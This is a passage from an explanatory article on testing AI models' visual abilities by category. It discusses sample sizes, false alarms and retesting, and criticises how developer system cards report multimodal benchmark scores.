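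People's time is the larger expense. At ten minutes per item, 600 items take 100 hours, and a reserve set of the same size takes another 100. That is easy to justify for a tool that reads scans or checks thousands of invoices a day, but hard for one that sorts holiday photographs. A buyer with less to spend should test fewer categories rather than put fewer items in each, because a test with 20 items in each of 30 categories can detect only huge changes. If even one category is too expensive to test properly, having a person check that step may be cheaper.

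The other objection is that small categories produce false alarms, and this risk is real. When eight unchanged categories are each checked for a decline at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. Corrections such as Holm's reduce that chance but make real declines harder to find. In the study where GPT-5.2 scored 81.7% on CT, the five models differed significantly on MRI questions overall (p = 0.03), but no two of them differed significantly after the correction.

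Retesting works better when fresh items are available. If a category shows a decline, a tester can run it again on the reserve set and act only if the decline reappears. The chance of a false alarm in both tests is 0.25% for one category and about 2% for at least one of the eight. However, this approach misses more real declines. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a decline, both will detect it only 64% of the time. In a critical category, a missed decline could lead to many wrong answers, while a false alarm would only delay the switch, so it is safer to keep the old model until the retest has ruled out a decline large enough to matter.

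### What developers report

Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, are little help with this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section called "Vision", but its tests measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that include images, not how well it interprets images.

OpenAI's launch page for the same model gives scores for finding items on a screen, reproducing mechanical parts in code, transcribing music and operating a computer. It has no separate results for counting, spatial relations or medical images. It gives each model's best score across reasoning settings, so scores in the same row may come from different settings.

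Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more careful. Anthropic gave its older models the same tests, reran those models on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 after its tasks changed, and added 95% intervals to most of the visual results. But the card includes only four visual tests and gives only overall scores for each. Chartography covers at least seven kinds of chart, from survival curves to wind roses, and GDP.pdf covers ten professional fields. Without a breakdown, a buyer can't tell whether the gain on Chartography came from every kind of chart or only some.

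The choice of tests also changes too often to show a trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, lists nine multimodal tests. Only two of them, GDP.pdf and the mechanical-parts test BenchCAD, also appear in September's card, which lists four.

Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 has two tests under "Multimodal understanding", Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives just one score for reading images, 73.5% on Chartography. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* announcement named three tests in its section on medical images. The older model used for comparison can also change. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complains that Google's safety report for that model switches between two older Gemini models so that the new one always wins. Switching like this would make a series of visual scores just as hard to interpret.

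More breakdowns alone wouldn't solve the problem, because each category could have too few tasks for a precise score. Chartography has 100 tasks, so seven equal categories would have about 14 each, with a standard error of 13 points at 50% accuracy. It would be more useful for developers to publish whether each model got each task right, for both old and new models. Buyers could then group the tasks to match their own work, combine similar tasks from several tests, and compare two releases on the same tasks.
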